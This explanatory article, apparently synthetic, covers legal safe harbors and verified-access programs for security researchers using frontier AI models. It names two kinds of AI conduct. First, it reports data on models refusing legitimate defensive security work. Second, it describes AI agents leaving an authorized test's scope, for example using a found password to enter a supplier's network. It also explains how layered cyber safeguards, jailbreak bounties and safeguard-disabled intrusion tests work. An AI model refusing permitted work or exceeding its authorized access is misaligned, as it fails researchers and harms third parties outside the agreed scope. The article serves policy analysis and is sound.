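# Safe Harbors and Verified Access for Security Researchers Using Frontier AI Models

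## What safe harbors and verified access are

Security researchers use attackers' methods to find flaws in software and hardware so that somebody can fix them. Suppose a researcher who runs a hospital's servers pastes a published security notice into an AI model and types "write a working exploit for this flaw". She wants to know whether an outsider could get in through the flaw and whether the patch she installed closes it. A criminal could type the same request to get the same program and use it to break into hospitals that have not installed the patch. The company that runs the model cannot tell from the text which of them is asking.

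Adding more explanation to the request helps little, because the criminal can also write that he works for the hospital. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives a milder example, "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from someone about to repair a program or attack it, and only the word "my" suggests that the person owns the code.

Safe harbors and verified access are two ways that law and industry accommodate honest security researchers. A *safe harbor* is a rule or promise that nobody will punish specified conduct, whoever engages in it. *Verified access* gives a restricted capability only to people or organizations that have passed a check. In 2026, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, often called frontier models, built verified access programs for hacking work. It is an open question how far experience with safe harbors can guide those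 programs.

A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software or hardware that lets someone do what the owner did not intend. (The *vulnerability* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, also covers weak procedures and internal controls.) An *exploit* is code or a procedure that makes use of a vulnerability. In a *penetration test*, assessors try to get around a system's security features while "working under specific constraints", according to the NIST definition reproduced in Open Risk Manual's *Penetration Testing*. A major constraint is the *scope*, the systems and techniques that the tester is authorized to touch or use. Someone hired to test a shop's website who enters its payroll server has left the scope, even if they use the same commands that were allowed on the website.

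The National Security Archive's *Cyber Glossary* defines a *red team* as a group authorized to imitate an adversary's attack on an organization. Red teams go further than penetration testers. In the NIST text that ATO Pathways republishes, they test the whole organization's defenses, including its staff, whom they may try to trick by email or telephone.

The activities in these definitions would be crimes without authorization. This is why much of the work consists of *dual-use requests*, which serve defense and attack equally well. The tools are dual-use too. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reported that attackers had adopted AI hacking frameworks originally designed for red teams.

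### Judging conduct and checking people

A safe harbor protects researchers from punishment if they stay within written terms set by a legislature, a prosecutor's office or a company. The terms usually describe some form of *good-faith security research*, which means testing for flaws in a way meant to avoid harm and to get the flaws fixed. The US Justice Department's definition, for example, depends on why and how someone tested. A researcher does not have to apply or identify herself before she starts. A prosecutor, a judge or the company compares her conduct with the terms only if someone complains. If it does not fit, she is in the same position she would have been in without the safe harbor.

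Under verified access, the owner of a capability withholds it from applicants until it approves them. The owner decides who is eligible and what evidence counts, then does the *credentialing*, which means checking applicants' identity, skill, employer or record to decide whom to trust. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, for instance, individuals show a government photo ID, users normally accept *data retention* (the provider keeps prompts and outputs for a time to detect misuse), and the company may narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees violations of its policies. The result is *differentiated access*, in which different users get different models, or the same model with different safeguards.

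A safe harbor protects researchers from a threat such as legal action, but it doesn't give them tools. Verified access gives approved users a tool, but they can still face legal action for breaking into a stranger's server. A researcher may well need both.

Safe harbors and verified access also fail in different ways. A safe harbor judges people after they act, which works only if someone can find them and the harm in the meantime is bearable. A ransomware gang that expects never to face a court has no reason to follow good-faith rules. Verified access avoids this problem by checking people beforehand, but the owner has to predict their conduct from documents. The check may reject a gifted hobbyist who has no employer or certificates and approve a dishonest employee of a respected firm.

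Safe harbors and verified access also differ in how a researcher can contest a decision. A researcher accused of violating a safe harbor's terms can argue about what she did. An applicant refused verified access has not yet done anything with it, so she can argue only about who she is and what her documents prove.

Real arrangements mix the two. OpenAI, for example, checks who users are before approving them, and still judges what they do against its usage policies.

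### People who test AI and people who test with AI

Two groups go by the name of AI security researcher, and they have different problems.

One group of researchers tests AI systems for flaws. They look for *jailbreaks*, which are prompting methods that get around a model's safeguards, or try to make a model do other things its developer meant to prevent. Anthropic invites some of this work through a program on HackerOne, a platform for reporting flaws, where researchers can submit jailbreaks of the cyber safeguards on its model Claude Fable 5. A promise not to punish researchers matters a lot to this group, because trying to get forbidden output from a model looks like misuse whatever the purpose, and the provider can close their accounts.

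The other group uses AI to test something else, such as a browser, a router or an employer's network, but the model refuses to help. Promising not to punish a penetration tester doesn't get the exploit written, so this group asks for access to the capabilities it needs. Verified access is the usual way to provide that. The two groups overlap, because someone who wants to show that a jailbreak is serious may have to use it to get a working exploit from the model, and would then have that exploit in their possession.

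Proposals for safe harbors in AI evaluation concern people who test AI. OpenAI's and Anthropic's access programs, the unapproved use of Anthropic's Mythos model, and the US order of June 2026 to bar foreign nationals concern people who test with AI. Anti-hacking law, *vulnerability disclosure programs* (published channels for reporting flaws to an organization, with rules for testing) and *bug bounties* (disclosure programs that pay for valid reports) developed around ordinary software but affect both groups. Microsoft's early sharing of vulnerability details, Apple's research iPhones, licensed attack software and professional credentials are not AI cases. They are relevant mainly to people who test with AI, because in each case someone had to decide whom to trust with something attackers would also want.

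### How cyber safeguards work and why they block honest work

*Cyber safeguards* are the trained refusals, automated classifiers and monitoring that limit a model's help with hacking. Companies stack them because each one leaks.

Refusal training teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests, which is easiest when the harm is obvious, as with a request to steal passwords. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company's Astra model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve still got past this layer.

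Classifiers are separate AI systems that run alongside the model and block what they recognize as dangerous. Some of OpenAI's classifiers use the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a request. Monitoring covers each account's activity over a longer period, since an attacker can spread a job over many conversations that each look harmless. OpenAI also applies stricter limits to accounts it considers higher risk, so the same question can get an answer on one account and a refusal on another.

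The classifiers are where most of the line-drawing happens, and Anthropic has described its lines for Claude Fable 5 in some detail. It sorts requests into four categories:

- *Prohibited use* covers things like ransomware and the sabotage of power or water systems, which offer attackers far more than they offer defenders.
- *High-risk dual use* covers exploit development, penetration testing, red teaming and bug bounty work.
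- *Low-risk dual use* includes scanning public systems and finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find.
- *Benign use* includes debugging, installing patches and reading logs.

Anthropic aimed to block everything in the prohibited and high-risk categories and to allow everything benign. In the low-risk category, it expects many requests to go through but deliberately blocks a large fraction, which it calls the "safety margin". A classifier is never certain, so its operator has to choose how suspicious a request must look to be blocked. A lower threshold stops more attackers but also more honest users. Anthropic made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for its earlier models.

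Honest work gets blocked for two reasons. Some of it falls within the margin and is blocked by mistake or out of caution. Anthropic deliberately blocks other honest work, including most of what a penetration tester does. According to Anthropic, legitimate high-risk work differs from an attack in who is doing it and under what authorization. Neither fact is in the prompt, so a classifier evaluating a request for an exploit can't check the tester's contract with the hospital.

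Stating authorization in the prompt may even make models more likely to refuse. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) tested three models on 2,390 prompts from student defenders in the US National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where teams protect live systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of the prompts overall, including 34.3% of those about malware analysis and 43.8% of those about system hardening (closing off weak points in a system). They refused 21.8% of the prompts in which students stated their permission or defensive role, compared with 11.6% of the rest.

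Students may have mentioned permission mainly when they were asking for something sensitive, which would explain part of that gap. But when Campbell and colleagues reworded prompts to remove the statement, the refusal rate on the same tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, so the statement itself probably caused some of the refusals. All three models date from 2024, and the count includes vague answers as well as flat refusals, so the percentages don't show how often models in late 2026 refuse. The underlying problem remains, because anyone, including an attacker, can type "I am authorized", and a model that always accepted the claim would have no safeguard left.

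Under verified access, researchers submit their claim to be doing legitimate security work outside the prompt, and someone checks it. According to an earlier version of Anthropic's help page for its Opus and Sonnet models, approval through the verification program could lift blocks on high-risk dual use, but prohibited uses stayed blocked. In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, stopped a request with an error message that linked to the application form. Helton was approved for dual-use work a few days after registering.

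A researcher with a project can tolerate a wait of a few days, but that is too long for someone whose network is under attack that night. The companies acknowledge that the blocks also affect legitimate users. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI warned that its extra checks could slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive security, and that it expected more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted.

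### What the models could do by December 2026

How much friction from safeguards is worth accepting depends on the misuse they prevent. *AI and Cybersecurity*, a November 2026 report from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that AI had increased the reach and speed of attacks and had also strengthened defense, for instance by finding vulnerabilities in source code. In one example, from February 2026, a low-skilled attacker used several commercial AI services in a widespread campaign with stolen passwords. In another, from June, attackers had AI agents test malicious code against different security products to find out what the products would miss. GAO also noted that there are no widely accepted criteria for assessing what generative AI can do in offense or defense, which makes any single test result hard to interpret.

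A few days later, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network it had spent five months designing, building and securing. The network had stronger security controls than AISI's earlier test networks and no planted route in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, without human help. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 out of 11, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

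*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the models started with a connection to the network but no login for its Windows domains, and had to recover the scrambled password of the top administrator in the research division. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. In April, the best model AISI had tested, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, completed a much weaker network in 3 of 10 attempts.

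The network had automated protection on its machines, but no people or AI systems responded to the intrusion, so a company with an alert security team would be a harder target. AISI had also turned off one family of Windows protections for technical reasons. Zorz notes that a misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines, which gave them a better starting position than AISI intended. Still, the jump since April is too large for these details to explain.

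AISI ran the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, which is the most important test condition for access programs. OpenAI's ordinary customers don't get a model in that state. The tests therefore show what the models can do without the safeguards, and roughly what is at stake when a company relaxes them for someone.

In the autumn of 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre was seeing much more ordinary attacks. It reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, but according to Martin it added that none of the weaknesses were new and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. It attributed the spread largely to easily available hacking frameworks, combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. Restricting the strongest models keeps the ability that AISI measured away from most people, but it does not stop someone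 from attacking an old weakness with an open model, which anyone can download and run without applying for access.

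## Legal protection for good-faith hacking

A researcher who gets a working exploit from an AI model still needs the legal right to run it against someone else's computer. In the United States, that right depends mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a 1986 federal law against accessing computers without authorization. The Act has no exception for security research. Since 2015, a Supreme Court ruling, a series of copyright exemptions and a policy for federal prosecutors have each removed some of the legal risk for good-faith researchers, but none of them prevents a state prosecutor from bringing charges or a company from suing.

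### What "without authorization" means

The Act applies to outsiders who use a computer without permission and to insiders who exceed their permission. *Supreme Court Narrows Reach of Federal Computer-Fraud Law* describes a long debate among appeals courts over when insiders exceed their permission. On the broadest reading, they did so whenever they broke the owner's rules for using the computer. The digital rights group EFF objected that this reading let companies make their own terms of service criminally enforceable. Researchers had particular reason to worry, because terms of service often forbid the probing that finds security flaws.

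The Supreme Court took up the question in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). According to the ABA Journal's *Supreme Court takes a byte out of computer crime law*, a Georgia police officer had run a license-plate search on his department's computer system for money. He had permission to use the system, but not for that purpose.

The dispute was partly about the word "so". Under the Act, people exceed authorized access when they use a permitted login to get information they are not entitled "so" to obtain. The government took "so" to cover the circumstances of the search, which would make it a crime to run a search for a forbidden purpose. Six of the nine justices took it to mean "through the access the user already has". The officer could reach the license-plate records with his own login, so he had not broken this law, even if his search was wrong in other ways.

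Justice Amy Coney Barrett called the test a "gates-up-or-down inquiry", as quoted in Project DISCO's *So, the Supreme Court Preserves Security Research from the CFAA*. Someone either can or cannot enter a given part of a computer, and the reason for entering doesn't matter. Mann notes in *Diverse six-justice majority rejects broad reading of computer-fraud law* that the Justice Department had pressed the opposite view in recent years.

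Project DISCO's title is accurate for researchers who stay within what their own login lets them access. Suppose a researcher opens an account on a shopping site under a false name, against the site's terms, to check whether it leaks her order history. After *Van Buren*, that would be hard to prosecute. But if she changes a number in the web address and another customer's order appears, she has arguably entered an area that was closed to her, even though nothing stopped her. Finding a vulnerability often means getting past a restriction that the owner believed was working, and the ruling does little to protect researchers who do that.

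The Court also left some doubt about what counts as a gate. Akin Gump's *Landmark Supreme Court Decision on Federal Anti-Hacking Law* points out that the opinion does not specify how a wrongdoer must get around one. A password is obviously a gate, but it is less clear whether a contract term can be one.

### The copyright exemption for security research

Section 1201 of the 1998 Digital Millennium Copyright Act can restrict security research even on a device the researcher owns. It generally forbids bypassing a digital lock that controls access to a copyrighted work, which includes software. For example, a researcher who buys an insulin pump may have to break the manufacturer's encryption to examine its software.

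Congress wrote some permanent exemptions into the law, including one for security testing, Section 1201(j). The security company Rapid7 (2017) explained that this exemption falls short because researchers still have to get authorization before they bypass the lock. A manufacturer that doesn't want its product tested can refuse. Congress also set up a procedure for temporary exemptions, which the U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems for Access Control* (2024) describes. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant them on the recommendation of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office.

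The 2015 rulemaking produced the first broad exemption for good-faith security research. It covered consumer devices, cars and some medical devices, but most of it did not take effect until a year later. SC Media reported that the change followed legal action by EFF against the Copyright Office and the Justice Department. In 2018, the Librarian dropped the list of device types and the condition that testing take place in a controlled environment.

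Until 2021, researchers also lost the exemption if their work violated any other law. The 2021 rulemaking removed that condition, though researchers remained liable under those other laws. In *The Copyright Office expands your security research rights* (2021), GitHub welcomed the breadth of the new exemption, which includes privacy research, and expected it to give developers more confidence in practices such as unscrambling other companies' code to see what it does.

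In the 2024 round, the Register received 37 petitions to renew existing exemptions and recommended renewing every exemption for which someone had petitioned, according to Mondaq's *Final Rule Issued in the US Copyright Office's Ninth Triennial Section 1201*. The security exemption therefore continued, but the Office refused a new exemption for AI research, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024).

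The exemption has expanded in almost every round, but it must be renewed in 2027. It lifts only the copyright ban, so if the insulin pump sends readings to the manufacturer's server, the researcher may take the pump apart, but the CFAA still applies to the server.

### The Justice Department's charging policy of May 2022

The copyright exemption had its widest influence through its definition of good-faith research. In May 2022, the Department of Justice directed federal prosecutors for the first time not to charge such research under the CFAA. The department's *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* policy, part of its manual for prosecutors, uses a three-part definition that the Register of Copyrights had recommended in 2021.

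The researcher's purpose in accessing the computer must be "solely" to test for, investigate or correct a security flaw. Someone who enters a server to look for a flaw and then reads the staff's email is no longer acting solely for that purpose. The definition does not mention payment, so hoping for a bug bounty does not clearly disqualify anyone. Prosecutors should decline a case if the available evidence shows both that the conduct was good-faith research and that the defendant intended it to be. A researcher with dated notes and a draft report to the owner is therefore much safer than one who has to explain her intentions afterwards.

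*Avoidance of harm.* The researcher must work in a way "designed to avoid any harm" to individuals or the public. The policy does not list forbidden techniques, and the word "designed" puts the focus on her plan and precautions. A careful test could still qualify if it unexpectedly crashed a server. Someone who ran an untried exploit on a hospital's live systems would have trouble qualifying, even if nothing broke.

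*Use of the findings.* The researcher must use what she learns "primarily" to promote the security or safety of that class of devices, machines or online services, or of the people who use them. "Primarily" is looser than "solely", so she could give a conference talk that also helps her career. The definition does not require her to report the flaw to the owner, so she could meet it even if she warned users publicly over the company's objections. She would find it very hard to meet the definition if she sold the exploit to a buyer who wants the flaw to stay open.

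Other parts of the policy help researchers regardless of good faith. Prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorized. In cases about exceeding authorized access, they must generally point to a division that the owner built in code or configuration. For federal prosecutors, this settles most of what *Van Buren* left open about gates. Lying on a dating profile in violation of the site's terms can no longer lead to a federal hacking charge, but entering another user's account still can. An owner can also revoke permission: once a researcher has received and understood a clear cease-and-desist letter, the Department treats her further access as unauthorized, and she would have to rely on the good-faith definition alone.

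The policy names only one form of bad faith, extortion. Someone who looks for security holes in order to extort the owner gets no protection, even if they call it research. A hacker who threatens to publish customers' data unless the company pays is clearly extorting it. The policy gives no guidance on a case that worries companies more often, in which a stranger reports a real flaw and asks, without an open threat, how much the report is worth to the company.

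The policy's largest gaps arise because it binds only federal prosecutors. States have their own computer crime laws and prosecutors. The CFAA also carries civil penalties, as Kaufman & Canoles' *Department of Justice Updates Criminal Enforcement Policy for CFAA Violations* notes, so a company can sue a researcher whom the Department would not charge. A company can promise not to sue, but according to HackerOne, such a promise covers only that company's own legal action.

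The protection is legally weak even against federal prosecutors. Under its last paragraph, the policy creates no rights that a party can enforce in court. A researcher charged despite the policy can try to persuade the prosecutor or the Department's computer crime specialists, whom prosecutors must consult before charging, but she can't ask a judge to dismiss the case on the ground that the prosecutor ignored the policy. In *Van Buren*, the government failed to persuade the Court that its charging policy would prevent abuse of a broad law, yet the main federal protection researchers received a year later was also a charging policy.

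### The Coalfire arrests

Written permission from a client should be safer than any of this. Gary De Mercurio and Justin Wynn had such permission in September 2019, when they worked for the security firm Coalfire. The Iowa Judicial Branch, which runs the state's courts, had hired the firm to test its security, including that of its buildings. In *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* (2026), they say the job covered five locations and the client had specifically asked for covert entry after hours. At one building, a state trooper found them, verified their authorization and let them continue.

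At the Dallas County courthouse, the testers found a door unlocked late at night. They closed it, got past it again to document the weakness, set off the alarm, and waited for the police. By their account, six deputies and officers checked their identities and authorization and told them they were free to go. Then the sheriff arrived and had them taken to jail.

Prosecutors charged the penetration testers with felonies that carried up to seven years in prison. Briefly's *County pays $600,000 to pentesters it arrested for assessing courthouse security* reports that the testers spent about 20 hours in jail before their release on $100,000 bail, and that prosecutors later reduced the burglary charges to misdemeanor trespassing.

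The client did not fully support the two Coalfire testers. The rules of engagement allowed physical attacks, including lockpicking, as long as the testers caused no significant damage. But after the arrests, the Judicial Branch said it "did not intend, or anticipate" forced entry into a building, according to SC Media's *Burglary charges dropped against Coalfire pen testers*. The county dismissed the charges after talks with Coalfire. The two men sued for wrongful arrest and defamation, and the county settled in January 2026, more than six years after their night in jail. Slashdot's *County Pays $600,000 To Pentesters It Arrested For Assessing Courthouse Security* relays an Ars Technica report of the settlement.

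A federal hacking policy would not have helped the testers, because county officers had arrested them for burglary under state law. Their authorization failed to protect them. A state body had granted it for a county courthouse, and the client and the testers understood its scope differently. The deputies accepted the authorization, but the sheriff rejected it and had the final say that night. De Mercurio and Wynn say that Iowa later enacted restrictions that sharply limit this kind of testing, so the case may have left later testers in the state with less freedom to do such work.

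### Statutory protection in Belgium, Portugal and Britain

The American policy's main shortcoming is that defendants cannot raise it in court, as they could a statute. Since February 2023, a Belgian statute has let people look for vulnerabilities in an organization's systems without asking first. They must not intend to defraud or harm anyone, and they may do only what is necessary to show that a flaw exists. They must promptly report the flaw to the organization and the national cybersecurity center, and get the center's agreement before publishing.

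Portugal followed with a decree-law that the government published on December 4, 2025 and that, according to Cruz Santos (2026), in *The new Portuguese Legal Regime on Cybersecurity*, was to enter into force on April 3, 2026. Woolslayer (2025), in *A Safer Future for Security Research*, goes through the conditions. The researcher must:

- act only to find vulnerabilities, using proportionate methods
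- report a flaw immediately to the system's owner, the data holder and the national cybersecurity authority
- avoid disrupting systems, altering data or copying it unnecessarily
- refrain from denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system with traffic), phishing and other trickery, stealing credentials and installing malware
- delete any data within 10 days after the owner fixes the flaw.

These rules are much more definite than the American ones. A Portuguese researcher can check most of them before starting, but can also lose protection more easily, for instance by reporting late. The condition about money is harder to interpret. Woolslayer describes it as a ban on improper financial gain, whereas Infosecurity Magazine's *Portugal Revises Cybercrime Law to Protect Security Researchers* reports that researchers must not seek any economic advantage. The difference matters to bug bounty hunters,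 who are paid for reporting flaws. Before the law took effect, a lawyer quoted in VdA's *Cybersecurity law* (2025) supported its aim but warned that applying it could bring risks.

In Britain, the Computer Misuse Act of 1990 still has no defense for security research. Members of Parliament have tried several times to add one by amending other bills. The CyberUp Campaign, which lobbies for reform, reports in its *Latest News* that sponsors withdrew several of these amendments, most recently in February 2026 after ministers gave assurances. The security minister, Dan Jarvis, had promised in December 2025 to look at a statutory defense, and the government announced reform of the Act in the King's Speech of May 2026.

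The UK government's plans were far narrower than campaigners had hoped, according to people briefed on them who spoke to the news site The Record. Its article *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* reports that the legal defense would cover only the scanning of internet-facing systems. Researchers would have to stop as soon as they identified a vulnerability, so they couldn't confirm it was real, although system owners routinely want proof before they act. Only British nationals accredited by the UK Cyber Security Council would qualify, which is about 300 people, or 0.4% of the skilled workforce.

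Britain's safe harbor for conduct would thus also require credentials, as verified access does. It is hard to see why a scan that is harmless when an accredited person runs it should be a crime when a hobbyist does. Jen Ellis, who advises the government on cyber policy, told The Record that such rules would "criminalise the individual, not the act". The government worries, as The Record understands it, that a broad defense would give malicious hackers legal cover. Requiring accreditation would reduce that risk, but it would also exclude many of the people who report flaws.

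As of summer 2026, the government still expected to make the change through a forthcoming National Security Bill, according to the CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign mentioned as several peers call for CMA reform*. That bill is separate from the UK Parliament's *National Security (State Threats) Act 2026*, which deals with bodies that work for foreign powers.

### Evidence that the rules changed anything

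The American policy may have prevented very few prosecutions. *Department of Justice Revises Policy for Charging Cases* (Marañon, 2022) quotes Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco saying that the department had "never been interested" in prosecuting good-faith research. Morrison Foerster's *Justice Department Revises Cyber Crime Charging Policy to Shield Good-Faith Security Research* describes the policy as putting a longstanding informal position in writing. If these accounts are right, there were few such prosecutions to prevent. Outsiders can't easily check, because the policy does not require the department to publish the cases it declines, and a decision not to charge someone seldom leaves a public record.

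Putting the position in writing could still have changed what researchers were willing to do. Ilona Cohen of HackerOne told CyberScoop, in *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*, that the policy gave researchers "the comfort" to do their testing. Her view is informed, but it is not a measurement, and HackerOne's business depends on such testing. The British evidence is also testimony. Industry bodies told The Record that some British firms already route sensitive research through countries with clearer laws, though they did not say how many. This suggests that legal risk affects at least where people do the work.

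The British cybersecurity industry argues that Germany, France, the Netherlands, Belgium and the United States all have less restrictive rules than Britain, and that none has reported difficulty prosecuting cybercriminals as a result. This is a reasonable reply to the fear that criminals would use legal protection as cover, but a lack of complaints is weak evidence, and the industry wants the reform. Portugal's law is too recent to provide much evidence.

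### When an AI agent does the hacking

Suppose the hospital's researcher gives the job to an AI agent, which chooses its own steps for several hours. The Justice Department's policy dates from before such agents were common and does not mention them, so how it applies here depends on its general wording.

If the hospital has authorized the test, the agreement allows automated tools, and the agent stays within scope, using an agent changes little, because it is a tool like any other scanner. If the researcher has no permission and relies on good faith, the definition doesn't require a human to carry out each step. But she would have to show that she *designed* the test to avoid harm, and with an agent the design consists largely of the limits she set: which addresses it could reach, which actions needed her approval, and whether she was watching.

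The hard case is an agent that leaves its scope, as some have done. It might find a stored password on the hospital's server and use it to enter a supplier's network. She did not intend that and may not have known about it. Under the policy, prosecutors are not to bring a case of unauthorized access unless the defendant knew the relevant facts. That protects her fairly well against a federal charge for the first intrusion, but much less if she sees the supplier's name in the logs and lets the agent continue. The policy also does not stop the supplier from suing her.

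The foreign rules fit agents less well. In Portugal, an agent that steals a credential uses a forbidden technique, whatever its operator intended. The models that broke into the British government's simulated network had to recover an administrator's password, so a researcher who let an agent attack a similar real network would probably lose Portugal's exemption. Under the British plans, accredited researchers would have to conduct tests personally, and The Record found that the proposals did not address whether an AI system's work could count. Sabeen Malik of Rapid7 told Computer Weekly that the 1990 Act was never designed for automated testing at machine speed and that it leaves British researchers exposed to criminal risk.

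Disclose.io, a project that campaigns for legal protection of security researchers, reviewed ten US state AI bills in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026), including four that had become law in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. None of the bills makes a researcher liable for anything or contains a safe harbor for authorized research that uses a frontier model. They require large AI developers to plan for catastrophic risks, which in most of the bills include cyberattacks that kill or injure dozens of people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

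An ordinary penetration test falls far short of that. Disclose.io raises an indirect concern, which it labels an inference, that a developer with a legal duty to reduce the risk of cyberattacks has one more reason to refuse an ambiguous request. Michigan's bill refers to any cyberattack "assisted by a foundation model", without excluding access the owner had authorized. Connecticut's law defines a cyberattack as access without authorization or beyond what was authorized, so an authorized test doesn't count as one. Connecticut developers therefore don't have to treat such a test as part of the risk, but the law doesn't prevent them from blocking it.

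## Vulnerability disclosure and bug bounty programs

Anti-hacking laws mostly punish access without authorization, and the owner of a computer can authorize anyone. An organization can therefore remove much of the legal risk to researchers by publishing an invitation to test its systems. In a vulnerability disclosure program, anyone who follows the published rules is authorized to test, without a contract and often without giving a name.

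### From full disclosure to fixed deadlines

In the 1990s, researchers who privately reported a flaw often got no answer, or a legal threat. Many turned to *full disclosure*, immediately publishing all the details on mailing lists such as Bugtraq. They argued that users can't protect themselves from a flaw they don't know about, and that companies fix flaws faster when publicity embarrasses them. Software companies replied that publication showed attackers how to exploit a flaw before a patch existed. They preferred what Microsoft later called *coordinated disclosure*, in which the researcher reports privately and publishes once there is a fix.

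Coordinated disclosure can let a company keep the researcher waiting forever, so fixed deadlines were adopted as a compromise. The best known is the 90-day deadline set by Project Zero, a team Google created in 2014 to find flaws in widely used software, including other companies' products. After 90 days the team publishes the flaw, whether or not a patch is ready. In January 2015 it published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft's scheduled patch, over Microsoft's objections. Soon afterwards it added a 14-day grace period for companies about to release a fix.

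By Project Zero's own count, companies fixed 93% of the 376 flaws it reported under the deadline from 2019 through 2021. The average time to a fix fell from about 80 days in 2018 to 52 days in 2021. But Project Zero is a well-known team at one of the world's largest companies, and a hobbyist who announces a deadline has much less leverage.

### Hack the Pentagon and the 2020 directive

The US federal government ran its first bug bounty, Hack the Pentagon, in spring 2016. For a little over three weeks, the Defense Department let outsiders attack five of its public websites. Participants had to register and be US persons, and they had to pass a criminal background check to collect a reward. More than 1,400 people registered, about 250 of them filed at least one report, and 138 reports were valid. The program cost about $150,000, roughly half of which went to the hackers. That is a low price,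 about $1,100 per valid flaw. Defense Secretary Ash Carter, who was promoting the program, estimated that an outside firm would have charged more than $1 million for a comparable audit.

In November 2016, the Department opened a standing disclosure program that paid nothing and let anyone in the world take part. It had received 50,000 reports by March 2024.

Civilian agencies had to follow after September 2020, when the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued Binding Operational Directive 20-01. It gave each agency 180 days to publish a disclosure policy and two years to bring all its internet-accessible systems into scope. Agencies had to promise not to pursue legal action over good-faith testing. The directive also barred them from requiring reporters to identify themselves and from limiting testing to vetted people or US citizens. Four years earlier, the government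 had required background checks before paying researchers.

The change makes sense for systems that anyone on the internet can already reach, because vetting testers would turn away helpful strangers without stopping attackers. A document published by the Senate Commerce Committee argues similarly that criminals don't wait for a program to open and gain nothing by joining one, so it hardly matters whether the organizer can tell them from researchers.

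This reasoning no longer holds once testers receive something attackers don't already have. For sensitive internal systems, the Defense Department hired Synack, a company that checks its hackers' identities and skills before it gives them work.

### How a program authorizes a stranger

In the earlier example, a researcher changes a number in a shop's web address and sees another customer's order. If the shop has a program, she can look up beforehand whether the website is in scope. Under typical rules of conduct, she must stop once she has confirmed the flaw, and she may not download other customers' records or overload the site. In a safe harbor clause, the shop promises not to take action against her. A reporting channel gets her message to someone who understands it, and many programs set a deadline for a reply or a fix.

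In 2022, HackerOne introduced standard wording for the safe harbor clause. The definition of good-faith research in HackerOne's *Gold Standard Safe Harbor Statement* is nearly identical to the one in the Justice Department's charging policy. The rest consists of promises by the organization that adopts it:

- *"Authorized activity."* The organization declares good-faith research authorized in advance. This matters more than a promise not to sue, because a lack of authorization is the core of a hacking charge.
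- *"We waive any relevant restriction."* The waiver stops a company from inviting tests in its disclosure policy and prohibiting them in its terms of service.
- *"Good faith effort to comply."* A researcher who tries to follow the program's rules and makes an honest mistake keeps her protection.
- *"While this program is active."* The promise covers research done while the program is running. The statement does not define "active", which leaves some doubt about programs that have paused submissions.
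- *"Will not bring legal action against you or report you."* This covers lawsuits and calls to the police. It explicitly includes bypassing technical protections on systems in scope, which could otherwise lead to a copyright claim.
- *"Take steps to make known."* If someone else takes the researcher to court, the organization will confirm that her research was in good faith. It does not promise to pay her lawyer.
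- *"Not able to authorize security research on third-party infrastructure."* If the shop rents its servers or uses an outside payment company, those companies have promised her nothing.

The statement has no procedure for disputes about whether someone acted in good faith. HackerOne says in its guidance that the organization should not decide this alone or withdraw protection retroactively. It tells the two sides to turn to common best practices if they can't agree, but doesn't name anyone to settle the dispute. In its own safe harbor, the code-hosting company GitHub reserves "the sole right" to decide. But GitHub is more generous about third parties. If a report affects another company, GitHub gets that company's written commitment not to pursue the researcher before sharing the details.

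New programs on HackerOne get the Gold Standard by default, but most programs there don't use it. pwnkit's *2026-05-06 HackerOne Program Audit* (2026) covers the 590 programs visible to one researcher account. Of these, 171 (29%) had adopted the statement and 135 had paused submissions. pwnkit's developers did the audit to find out where they could use their automated hacking tool.

A researcher whose report an organization rejects may have better recourse than one whom it accuses of bad faith. One example is curl, software that moves data over the internet and is in phones, cars and televisions. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, estimates in *The pressure* (2026) that it has perhaps thirty billion installations. Curl's disclosure policy requires its security team to explain each rejection. The project also aims to publish every report it has dealt with, including the wrong ones, so outsiders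 can judge the decision. If curl refuses to list a real flaw in the CVE catalog, the public register of known vulnerabilities, the researcher can appeal within the CVE program and have someone else list it.

### What the programs have produced

The curl bounty ran from April 2019 to January 2026 and paid just over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. The average payment, a little over $1,100, was about the same as in Hack the Pentagon, but it doesn't account for the time maintainers spent on reports. By September 2025 the project had received almost 600 reports, and someone on its team of seven typically replied within an hour, according to Stenberg's *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025).

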